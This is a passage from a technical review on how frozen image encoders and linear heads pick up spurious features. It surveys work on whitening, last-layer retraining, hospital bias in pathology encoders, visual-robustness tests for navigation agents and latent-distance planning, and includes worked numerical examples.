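Without whitening, the head used the spurious feature for most examples and used the noise features to memorize the roughly 100 exceptions. Adding noise features made memorizing easier and lowered test accuracy. With whitening, accuracy was almost perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and well above that of ordinary training when there were more. For the second case, Holstege and colleagues prove what the whitened weights converge to as the data grow. With this test's settings, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the output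 and the spurious feature about 0.02, regardless of the spurious feature's scale.

They then measured *worst-group accuracy* on three standard benchmarks. This is the head's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature it handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Benchmark | What the head predicts | Spurious feature | Effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
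| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | up 13.5 points |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | significant gain |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | a negation word | no significant change |

Many builders standardize by habit, but on Waterbirds standardization left the head about 10 points worse off than no treatment and 23.6 points worse off than whitening. The results were similar with a newer encoder, DINO, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned all the encoders on the benchmarks' skewed training data, so the gains may differ for a general-purpose encoder not trained on the task.

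### Where whitening fails

Whitening relies on the spurious feature being the one with high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this does not hold on MultiNLI, where negation words may not dominate the embedding and may be needed to judge some sentences. If the feature that matters has the highest variance, whitening removes a helpful preference for it.

It also needs training examples that break the pattern. In the door example, wall colour and lock always agree, so the training embeddings lie along a single line. Whitening only rescales that line, and the walls still account for 96% of the head's output. The builder could instead compute the variances from unlabelled pictures in which walls and locks vary independently. That would give the two features equal weight, but the output at a locked door in a blue room would be exactly 0, so the robot would have no basis for choosing.

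Whitening also causes problems when the embedding has about as many numbers as there are training examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample by chance, and whitening magnifies them enormously. In the artificial test, the noise adds a random error to each new output. Under the formulas of Holstege and colleagues, this error is typically about 0.1 with twice as many noise features as examples, but about 1 with only 1% more, which is as large as the core signal. A builder with 400 labelled images and an embedding of 384 numbers is close to the point where the error becomes this large. In their main experiments, Holstege and colleagues reduced the problem with a *shrinkage estimator*, which corrects the measured variances before whitening.

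High variance is also not the whole reason why heads follow spurious features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. In a simple case, the weight that the trained network gives to a cluster's direction is

π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is its distance from the origin and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With *m* = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. Scatter within the clusters therefore gives the common pattern an advantage that remains after training has finished.

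Lim and colleagues also show that this advantage can survive *spectral decoupling*, a method that penalizes large outputs. Holstege and colleagues prove that one form of spectral decoupling is the same as penalized logistic regression on whitened embeddings. Together, these results suggest that whitening won't remove the preference in every data set, even when the spurious feature has the highest variance.

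### Tissue images grouped by hospital

Pathology gives a good idea of how strongly a real encoder can represent something irrelevant. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences are visible in the images but have no medical meaning. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance and computed, over the whole set,

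robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

Nine of the ten encoders scored below 1, so a patch's neighbours shared its centre more often than its cancer type. The exception was Virchow2, which scored 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. An encoder that scattered the patches at random would score about 1, because two random patches in this data set share a cancer type as often as they share a centre, about 21% of the time. The index therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

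A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre an image came from with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. de Jong and colleagues then looked at the mistakes a nearest-neighbour classifier made on breast and colon images from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours behind a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the patch being classified. Among the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2, more than 95% did. An agent that copies its nearest stored case would make the same kind of mistake.

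*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) found the same robustness problem in all 20 encoders it tested on PathoROB, a larger benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the benchmark has around 100,000 patches, and the hospital can be predicted from the encoders' features with 88–98% accuracy. On one tumour data set, Phikon-v2's embeddings split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split first into normal and tumour tissue and then by hospital.

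BIFOLD also describes a model whose head, trained on such embeddings, associated a particular hospital with healthy tissue. The model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the embeddings afterwards reduced the errors across hospitals but did not eliminate them.

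Encoders do not seem to need to group images by hospital to represent tissue well. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains between 0.048 and 0.366, depending on the encoder. On one data set, neighbours shared a class slightly less often after fine-tuning, but this loss was small compared with the gains.

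### How much a new head can repair

Even if an encoder represents the hospital strongly, the head may not use it. In 2023, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued that retraining only the last layer of a network is enough to deal with spurious correlations. The builder keeps the encoder, collects data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and fits a new linear head. If this works, the encoder already contained the right feature and the old head made little use of it.

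The balanced data set can be small. In Holstege and colleagues' version, each sample contains the same number of images from every combination of label and spurious feature. They fit a head to each of ten such samples and average the results. The rarest of the four combinations in the Waterbirds validation set has 13 images, so a balanced sample has at most 52.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much of the damage from shortcuts comes from each part of a network. They took four kinds of image network pretrained on ImageNet and divided each into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They then trained some blocks on clean data, where the spurious feature carried no information about the label, and the others on skewed data, where it nearly always matched the label.

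On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 trained entirely on clean data had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 18.2% when trained entirely on skewed data. Training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% of the extra error, leaving an error rate of about 7.4%. Across all the networks and three data sets, a clean final layer removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error.

The opposite combination, a clean encoder with a final layer trained on skewed data, was even more effective. It left less than 1% of the extra error on Waterbirds and on a task with watermarked pictures, and between 0.1% and 17.5% on CelebA. So training the final layer on skewed data did most of its harm when the encoder had learned from the same data.

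This is encouraging for anyone who freezes an encoder, because the encoder's pretraining data usually doesn't contain the coincidences found in the building where the agent is trained. But the clean encoders in this experiment represented the core feature well because they had learned the actual task, and a general-purpose encoder may not represent it well.

Tsoy and Konstantinov found no single layer where the problem starts. In one network, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the contribution that the earlier layers made by representing a watermark. For CelebA, the fifth block accounted for 59–65% in each of the four networks. So a builder can't rely on a fixed rule for which layers to retrain or take embeddings from.

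Retraining the head has other limits:

- **It usually needs extra labels.** Someone has to record the spurious feature to balance the data. A later method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, needs these labels only for choosing its settings. It gives each example a weight of e^(−γ*p*), where *p* is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct answer. With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.05 counts about 43 times as much as one with *p* = 0.99.
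- **It can't restore what the encoder lost.** In the ResNet-18 example, a third of the extra error remained after the change of head. Holstege and colleagues also cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which retraining the last layer was not enough.
- **Whitening adds little to it.** Combining the two raised worst-group accuracy further on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.

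Retraining is hardest when there are very few examples, because a single example per class cannot be balanced across backgrounds. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with quieter backgrounds such as church bells, then gave classifiers one or five labelled examples of each sound. Accuracy fell sharply when the backgrounds no longer matched the classes, even when the classifiers used large, frozen, pretrained encoders. The size of the drop differed markedly between methods that scored about the same on ordinary tests, so the choice of head matters even with the encoder fixed.

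### Too many features or too few

Retraining the head can also help diagnose why an agent does well in training but badly in a new environment. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) retrain only the agent's head in the new environment, then compare the result with an agent trained there from scratch. They call the reward regained by the new head the *decision regret*, and any further reward that requires a new encoder the *recognition regret*.

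If a new head recovers most of the lost performance, the embedding is *over-specific*. It contains what the agent needs, but also irrelevant features that give the head different inputs for equivalent situations. If recovery requires a new encoder, the embedding is *under-specific*. It mainly contains features that happened to predict success in training.

Hüyük and colleagues demonstrated both cases in a small maze where the agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door. In training, the door was always red in the north of a wall, green in the centre and blue in the south. In testing, every door was grey. To produce different embeddings, the researchers hid parts of the image from some agents. They did the same in Pong, where a progress bar showed the elapsed time and irrelevant pictures appeared beside the playing field. Because their version of the game was deterministic, an agent could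 win in training by timing its moves from the bar alone.

The table shows how much reward the agents lost in the new environment, on a scale where the largest possible loss is about 1.

| Agent | What changed in testing | Total loss | Regained with a new head | Required a new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, full image | grey doors | 0.911 | 0.647 | 0.264 |
| Maze, real door hidden among false ones | grey doors | 0.837 | 0.230 | 0.607 |
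| Maze, colours hidden | grey doors | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pong, progress bar hidden | irrelevant pictures | 0.642 | 0.641 | 0.001 |
| Pong, only the progress bar visible | starting position | 0.954 | 0.217 | 0.737 |

The clearest over-specific case is the Pong agent that couldn't see the progress bar. New pictures beside the field ruined its play, but a new head on the same encoder restored almost all of its performance. The clearest under-specific case is the agent that saw only the bar, since no head can compute the ball's position from the time alone. The maze agent with the full image is harder to classify because the split between head and encoder varied widely from run to run.

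Distances between embeddings matched these diagnoses. For the maze agent with the full image, the embeddings of two mazes with the same door position but different colours were usually far apart. For the agent that couldn't identify the real door, the distance between embeddings depended only on the mazes' colours.

Hüyük and colleagues found that reducing the maze encoder's output from 64 channels did not improve the total loss. The decision regret fell, but the recognition regret rose as the encoder increasingly kept the door's colour instead of its position. Down to 16 channels, this rise was slight.

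These encoders were trained together with their agents. A frozen, general-purpose encoder seems more likely to be over-specific, because it learned to represent many kinds of images and was not trained on the coincidences in the agent's training environment. Fine-tuning it on data from that environment could make it under-specific. A collision would give the same test result as an under-specific embedding.

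### Ranking the candidates

A builder can estimate which features a head will follow before training it by measuring how strongly the embedding represents each feature and how well the feature predicts the correct action. Lim and colleagues call these *availability* and *predictability*. On real images, they found that the shortcut features were less predictive than the core features but more available, so ranking by predictability alone would have missed the shortcuts.

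For a linear head, the steps are:

1. List everything that varies between training scenes and could go with the correct action. Besides visible features such as wall colour, this includes the building, the camera, the time of day and the time since the start. The leading principal components may suggest others.
2. For each feature with two values, average the embeddings for each value, keeping the other features balanced. Let *s* be half the distance between the two averages. If both values are equally common, *s*² is the variance that the feature adds to the embedding.
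3. Find the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the correct action, and convert it to a correlation ρ by doubling it and subtracting 1. Agreement of 95% gives ρ = 0.9. A negative ρ is as useful to the head as a positive one, so only its size matters.
4. Rank the features by ρ*s*² / (*s*² + τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The score in the last step is how much the feature would contribute to the output of a head that used only that feature. It assumes the head is trained on average squared error plus a penalty of τ times the squared length of *w*. A feature with more than two values, such as the hospital, needs a version of the score that uses the variance between the group averages.

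This ranking for the household robot uses invented measurements. In 5% of the building's rooms, the usual link between wall colour and lock does not hold.

| Feature | *s* | Agreement | Score with τ = 0.001 | Score with τ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall colour | 0.15 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Daylight | 0.10 | 60% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Lock | 0.01 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

The lock is the only feature that is always right, but it ranks last, behind daylight, with the stronger penalty and first with the weaker one. The contrast is sharper when the walls and the lock are fitted together. The walls then contribute 0.84 and the lock 0.02 with the stronger penalty, compared with 0.04 and 0.95 with the weaker one.

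A real embedding also contains noise, and a head with a very weak penalty may use that noise to memorize the exceptions, as happened in the artificial test. The builder should check the chosen penalty on rooms outside the training data where walls and locks conflict.

If walls and locks agreed in every training room, lowering the penalty would not help. Even with no penalty, the walls would contribute 99.6% of the output. The builder would have to add rooms where walls and locks disagree, and enough of them that the head can't memorize each one.

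## Testing behaviour when only appearance changes

A ranking of features predicts which ones a head will use. The builder can test which features the finished agent actually uses by changing one visual feature of the scene, keeping the task the same and counting how often the agent still succeeds. The household robot's behaviour depends on the paint if its success rate falls after a repaint.

Many tests of visual robustness change layout, objects, lighting and camera together, so nobody can tell which change caused a failure. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) changed these factors one at a time.

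### One house in several versions

The agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and must find a named object, such as a bed. At each step it receives a 128 by 128 pixel image and moves forward 25 cm, turns 30 degrees or tilts its camera. It succeeds if the object is in view and within 1.5 m before 200 steps have passed.

Each agent trains in one version of a house. Srivastava and colleagues built copies of the house that each differ in one of six factors: surface materials (walls, floors and ceilings), lighting, sky, the look of the goal object, the look of the other objects, and clutter. The agent is tested in these copies without further training.

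The comparison is fair only if the task stays the same, so every copy had to pass three checks in the simulator:

- The agent can reach exactly the same floor positions as in the original house.
- It can reach every starting position used in the test.
- The house contains the same number of goal objects.

Agents can't push anything, so the furniture stays where it is. All versions of a house share the same 25 starting positions and headings, with the positions in parts of the floor where agents never started during training. The shortest route did change slightly, by up to 0.49 m, because a new bed or fridge has a different shape.

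The study covered eight types of agent. Five use PPO, a standard method that learns actions directly from trial and error. One of these trains its own encoder, another does so with randomly altered colours, and each of the other three uses a frozen encoder (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2). The remaining three types are *model-based*, meaning they learn to predict the results of their actions. They are DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, and TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 in place of its own encoder. Each type was trained five times in each of five houses, giving 200 agents.

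The table gives success rates after each single change. The colour shift is the Wasserstein distance between the pixel values before and after the change, on a scale from 0 to 255, averaged here over the houses.

| What changed | Colour shift | Average of eight agent types | PPO with its own encoder | TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Clutter | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
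| Lighting | 5.6 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Sky | 5.4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Other objects | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Goal object | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Surfaces | 27.6 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

These figures leave out five DreamerV3 runs that never learned the original house. The goal-object row covers the four houses where a suitable replacement existed.

New surfaces lowered success the most on average, and clutter did not lower it. PPO with its own encoder had also learned to recognize one particular bed or fridge. In the house with the fridge, swapping in a differently shaped one cut its success from 0.94 to 0.33. TD-MPC2's success stayed at 0.99 in the same house, so the new shape had not made the task harder.

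Each house had one goal in one place, so an agent could partly memorize where to go and use the wallpaper to work out where it was. A drop in success after a repaint may therefore come from losing these landmarks rather than from a mistake about what matters. Testing with many goals per house would show how much of the drop comes from lost landmarks. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that they measured success without examining the embeddings, so an agent that kept its score may still have embedded the original and repainted houses differently.

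### The same learner on different frozen encoders

Srivastava and colleagues also combined the changes in stages. The first stage has new surfaces, lighting and sky. The second also changes the look of the objects, and the third adds clutter.

| Agent | Original house | Surfaces, lighting, sky | And objects | And clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, own encoder | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| PPO on MAE | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
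| PPO on I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| PPO on DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2, own encoder | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The agents using the three frozen encoders scored almost the same in the original house, but after the first stage they scored 0.72, 0.47 and 0.35. Freezing alone gave no protection, since the agents using I-JEPA and MAE did no better at that stage than the one that trained its own encoder.

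I-JEPA and MAE have the same architecture here and differ only in how they were pretrained. Their ranking fits the earlier expectation that MAE would represent wall colour strongly. But the evidence for a gap between them is weak, because the 14-point difference in retained success at the second stage was not significant after correction for all 28 comparisons between agents. DINOv2 is a larger network trained on more pictures, so its lead can't be attributed to its training objective alone.

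TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 features was the most robust, scoring 0.81 and 0.83 in two repeat evaluations of the full shift. PPO scored only 0.66 with the same features, so robustness depends a good deal on the agent that uses them. Planning may explain the difference, but the two agents also differ in their learning algorithm and in how many parameters they train.

### Why the size of the image change predicts little

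A builder can't reliably predict how much a change will reduce success by measuring how much it alters the picture. Across all the changed houses, the colour shift had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average drop in success, but largely because the repaints cause both the largest colour shifts and the largest drops. The correlation was 0.37 among changes that left the surfaces alone and 0.11 among the repaints.

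The size of the colour change can be a badly misleading guide to how much an agent's success rate will fall. In one house, repainting changed the colours by about 71 grey levels and lowered PPO's success rate by 14 percentage points, whereas a new bed changed them by 1 grey level and lowered it by 41 points.

A colour histogram counts every pixel equally, regardless of position, but the head responds strongly only to changes in the embedding along directions it has learned to use. The few pixels that identify the bed can therefore affect its output more than all the wall pixels. The average difference between matching pixels does better, with a correlation of 0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints, because it keeps some information about where the picture changed. It still doesn't distinguish a change to the goal from a change to a vase.

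The kind of change matters as well as its size. New lighting and a new sky shift the colours by similar amounts, but PPO's success rate fell by 1 point with the lighting and by 19 with the sky. The new lighting works like a brightness control, while the new sky alters the balance of colours inside the room. In the house with the fridge, the sky shifted red by 17.5 grey levels and blue by 2.9. Under the new sky, the PPO agent trained with random changes of hue and saturation had a success rate of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the agent trained without them.

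### Why single losses do not add up

For PPO with its own encoder, the losses from the separate changes sum to 94 points, which would reduce its success rate to zero, but making all the changes together lowered it by only 64 points. For TD-MPC2 with its own encoder, the separate losses sum to 34 points, but the combination lowered success by 45.

Both results can arise in simple cases. Suppose new paint makes the household robot fail in 40 rooms out of 100, and new lighting makes it fail in 30. If those 30 rooms are among the 40, the two changes together cause 40 failures instead of 70, because a robot can fail only once per room. Now suppose another robot can find the door either by its colour or by the light under it. It would get a perfect score on each single test, because it could use whichever cue hadn't changed, but it couldn't find the door if both changed.

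How much a change lowers performance also depends on what has already changed. A new goal object lowered PPO's score by 36 points in an otherwise unchanged house, but by 20 points, from 0.37 to 0.17, when the surfaces, lighting, sky and other objects were already new.

The embeddings may provide a further reason. In the platform game described earlier, single changes mostly moved the embeddings along their main directions of variation. When Zelezetsky and colleagues changed the background, the look-alike characters and the agent's appearance together, more of the variation fell outside those directions. The head then receives kinds of input that none of the single changes produced.

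### The disagreement over model-based agents

The good result for TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 conflicts with an earlier finding that frozen encoders bring model-based agents little benefit (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

They tested eight families of public encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The ten tasks ranged from swinging up a pole to stacking cubes with a robot arm. Colours, sizes, objects or positions varied throughout training. They trained the agents on 80% of the possible variations and tested them on the other 20%. Agents that trained their own encoder usually learned at least as fast as those with frozen ones, and on average did better on the held-out variations.

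Schneider and colleagues attributed part of the problem to poor reward prediction. On a pendulum task, agents that predicted rewards less accurately tended to score lower on the main tasks (correlation −0.66). Errors in predicting the next state were more weakly correlated with those scores (−0.22). Encoders trained on the task also placed states with similar rewards closer together. This is consistent with the bisimulation metric, which a general-purpose encoder has not been trained to capture.

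Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated part of this experiment and then made the test harder. They used DreamerV3 with CLIP or DINOv2, each frozen, partly fine-tuned or fully fine-tuned, with three training runs per version.

In one task, a robot arm picks up household objects. The easy test used unseen objects in slightly different places, and the agent with its own encoder did best, as Schneider and colleagues had found. The hard test also changed the table from light wood, which it had been throughout training, to dark wood. The agent with its own encoder then did worse than one acting at random, and tended to turn its camera away from the table. The partly fine-tuned DINOv2 version's return (total reward) fell by 28%.

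The other task was motorway driving, with training in clear weather and tests in fog, rain and darkness. The agent with its own encoder lost 79% of its return under the milder change and 87% under the stronger one. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%. Full fine-tuning removed most of this robustness in the hardest tests of both tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues list three differences that might explain why their result contrasts with that of Schneider and colleagues, and they tested none of them:

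- **Variation in training.** Schneider's agents trained with many colours and sizes and met new values of the same factors. The house agents had never seen any of the factors vary.
- **The scenes.** Many of Schneider's tasks use simple graphics, while the simulated houses look more like the photographs on which the encoders were trained.
- **The connection.** In Schneider's agents the embedding passes through a single linear layer. TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 has a multi-layer network there.

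The evidence from the other two studies favours the first. Jones and colleagues kept the task, agents and robot the same, and the ranking of the encoders changed when they added a visual change that training had never included. An agent that trains its own encoder on many colours can learn to ignore colour, but an agent that has seen only light wood has not been trained to ignore differences between woods. A frozen encoder may then help because its pretraining covered many surfaces.

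The third explanation looks weakest. Schneider and colleagues report that several nonlinear layers did about as well as the single linear one, and Jones and colleagues found a benefit even though they also connected their encoders through a simple layer. The scenes could still matter for the simplest graphics.

A direct test would repaint the training houses using 80% of the available materials, keep the rest for testing, and run TD-MPC2 with and without frozen DINOv2. If the frozen encoder's advantage disappeared, variation in training would be the explanation. For someone building an agent, the case for a frozen encoder is much weaker if training can include the kinds of change the agent will meet.

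### Predicting transfer without running the agent

Training dozens of agents for every candidate encoder takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for faster measurements that predict how well an agent will generalize. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied such measurements in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, which is still an unusually large study. They trained 240 small encoders, each reducing an image to ten numbers, and 11,520 policies on top of them. The policies alone took about 87 processor-years.

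The robot was a single finger with three joints that had to touch a cube or push it to a target. The encoders trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained on only four of these. This let the researchers separately test colours that were new only to the policy and colours that were new to both the policy and the encoder.

The measurement that best predicted how well a policy would handle a change in appearance was a probe's error under the same kind of change. Träuble and colleagues used cubes of some colours to train probes for facts such as the cube's position, then measured the probes' error on cubes of other colours. Encoders with low errors on the new colours tended to give policies that also worked on new colours. Training the policy for the easier of the two tasks takes about 1,000 times as much computation as this probe.

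Probe accuracy on familiar images also predicted success when the colour was new only to the policy. When the colour was new to the encoder as well, neither probe accuracy on familiar images nor the policy's training reward predicted success well. A builder who expects unfamiliar scenes therefore needs to include them in the measurement.

On a real robot, Träuble and colleagues ran 960 policies that had trained only in simulation, and the probe's error on real images again helped predict which would work. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders had good scores and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube. These encoders learned from pictures of this one robot, so the result may not hold for large encoders trained on varied photographs.

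Later work has extended the search to such encoders, starting with Dong and colleagues' probes of scene state. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) computes a score from existing robot recordings, without training a policy, and compares it with published success rates for 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks. The correlation between score and success rate was 0.68 for policies that imitate demonstrations. It fell to 0.24 with the largest number of demonstrations, which fits the earlier point that more data can override an encoder's distances.

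Two papers from November 2026 show how such scores can fail. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) found that the error in reading the robot's actions from the embeddings tracked success well on one set of simulated tasks but did not reliably identify the best encoder. When measured on frozen encoders, this error also failed to predict which encoder would do best after fine-tuning. This matters because fine-tuning can change results substantially. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing DINOv2 cut average success from 97.0% to 77.2%.

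*La-JEPA* (2026) compares policies on a frozen encoder with and without extra training to predict the future. The extra training raised success but made a nearest-neighbour method less accurate at reading the right actions from the policy's internal features. A score that ranks different encoders correctly can therefore give the wrong ranking when the builder changes something else about the agent.

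In tests by Jones and colleagues, accuracy on ImageNet photographs correlated with return under the hardest changes at 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the robot arm, although Dong and colleagues had found ImageNet accuracy almost useless as a predictor. The results differ because Jones and colleagues compared fine-tuned encoders with frozen ones. Fine-tuning had made the encoders forget much of their pretraining, and ImageNet accuracy measured how much they had forgotten. Higher return under familiar conditions did not go with higher return under the hardest changes, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.50.

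A score that takes little compute is therefore most useful for shortening a list of encoders, and the agents built on the few that remain still need the full test.

### How many runs, scenes and changes a test needs

The house experiment gives a rough idea of how many training runs are needed to compare two types of agent. Each run has a *seed*, the number that fixes its random choices. Under changed appearance, an agent type's average over the five houses typically varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.08, or 8 points. With that much variation, a test needs about four seeds per agent type to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and about eleven to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

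The small number of houses is a bigger problem. Averaged over agent types, new surfaces lowered scores by 9, 11, 31, 32 and 58 points in the five houses. If these houses are treated as a random sample, the average loss of 28 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 53 points for houses of this kind. With 20 houses and the same spread, the margin would shrink to about 9 points either way. Srivastava and colleagues plot much narrower intervals because theirs account for the choice of seeds but not the choice of houses. The ranking of the factors is more certain than the size of the loss, since new surfaces still caused the largest average loss whichever house was left out.

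A builder limited to 25 runs should spread them over many scenes. If results vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 between houses and 0.2 between seeds, the average over five seeds in each of five houses has a standard error of about 0.10. Running one seed in each of 25 houses reduces this to about 0.06. A few scenes still need several seeds so that the builder can tell a difficult house from an unlucky run. Comparing two agents takes fewer scenes than measuring the loss itself, if both agents are tested in the same scenes.

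Each change also needs more than one version. The experiment repainted each house only once, so the house that lost 58 points may be hard to navigate without its old wallpaper, or the new wallpaper may be confusing. Two or three repaints per house would help separate these explanations.

Scores also vary by chance between evaluations of the same agents. In that same house, the saved TD-MPC2 agents on DINOv2 scored 0.38, 0.44 and 0.50 under the full shift in three evaluations. Conclusions can also depend on how long the agents train. After 150,000 steps, random colour changes during training gave PPO a 20-point advantage at the second stage of changes. After 300,000 steps, the advantage was 6 points, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two agents' losses included zero.

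Six factors can combine in 64 ways, which is too many to test on most budgets. Fourteen conditions cover the most useful combinations: the original scene, each factor changed alone, all factors changed together, and all factors changed except one, with each factor held fixed in turn. The last group reveals backup cues, such as the light under the door, that changing a single factor misses.

These tests all measure sensitivity to nuisance variation, so an agent with a collision, such as a household robot that can't see the lock, can pass every one of them. The builder should therefore also test at least one change that ought to alter the behaviour, such as locking the door without changing the walls, and check that the robot goes to fetch the key.

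## When the goal is a point in the embedding space

Some agents have no trained head that could learn to override the encoder's distances. The user shows them a picture of the desired result, and they choose the actions whose predicted outcome has the embedding closest to that of the picture. The distance between the two embeddings is the *latent planning cost*. The planner tries to minimize this distance, so its objective is similarity as measured by the encoder.

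### From a goal picture to an action

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner of this kind on frozen DINOv2 features. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a similar planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, that uses a frozen video encoder. Both repeat the same steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings, one for each patch of the picture.
2. A *world model*, a network trained on recorded images and actions, predicts the embeddings that a sequence of actions would lead to.
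3. The planner scores the sequence by the distance between the predicted final embeddings and the goal's. DINO-WM uses squared differences and V-JEPA 2-AC uses absolute ones.
4. The planner tries many random sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. This search is called the *cross-entropy method*.
5. The robot carries out only the start of the best plan (in V-JEPA 2-AC, a single action), takes a new picture and begins again.

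The world model needs no rewards, so the user can set a new task by supplying a picture of the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from about 62 hours of robot video and then controlled arms in two laboratories that weren't in those recordings. It moved the gripper to a target position in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of 20 trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

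For these pick-and-place tasks, the robot received three goal pictures instead of one, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner aimed at each picture for a fixed number of steps. With only the last picture, it would have had to plan much further ahead, because moving an empty gripper towards a cup does little to make the scene resemble a picture of the cup somewhere else.

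DINO-WM succeeded in at least 90% of 50 trials on each of four simulated tasks, including getting past a wall and pushing a T-shaped block. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patch embeddings with a single DINO vector for the whole image, its success rate fell from 96% to 58% on the wall task and from 90% to 44% on the pushing task.

The scale of each feature matters even more here than it does for a trained head. Suppose the household robot's goal is a photograph of an unlocked door in a room with open curtains. The door is currently locked and the curtains are closed. Unlocking the door would move the embedding by 0.02 and opening the curtains would move it by 0.30, in perpendicular directions. Unlocking the door would lower the squared distance to the goal by 0.0004, and opening the curtains would lower it by 0.09, which is 225 times as much. A planner with time for only one of the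 two opens the curtains. A better world model would not help, because the predictions are already correct.

In this simple picture, the wall colour doesn't affect which plan is chosen, since no action can change it and it adds the same amount to every plan's cost. Real encoders don't separate the background from the rest of the scene this cleanly, and the planner on DINOv2 features mentioned earlier failed in its maze when only the background changed.

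### Close to the goal but behind a wall

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studies a planner built on frozen I-JEPA features in two environments. In DotWall, a ball must reach a goal that may be on the other side of a wall with a doorway. In PointMaze, the ball moves through a U-shaped corridor.

To examine the cost function separately from the world model's errors, they placed the ball at every legal position, rendered an image and measured its distance to the goal image. Close to the goal, the distance was often a good guide. Farther away, the distance could be lower for a position across the wall from the goal than for positions on the way to the doorway. DINOv2 had the same kind of fault, though how badly each encoder did varied with the goal.

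The planner looks only a short way ahead, so if a plan ends before the ball gets through the doorway, the detour seems to lead away from the goal. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that this can stop a planner completely, even if its predictions and search are perfect.

In their example, each situation is a point (*s*, *s*²) on a curve and the goal is at *s* = 2. One action can raise *s* by at most 1/8. The squared distance to the goal is

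(*s* − 2)² + (*s*² − 4)².

At *s* = −1.5 this is 15.3. It rises to 18 at *s* = −1 and 20 at *s* = 0, and does not drop below 15.3 until *s* passes 0.59, which takes at least 17 actions from the start. Looking five actions ahead, a planner finds only increases, so it never leaves the start.

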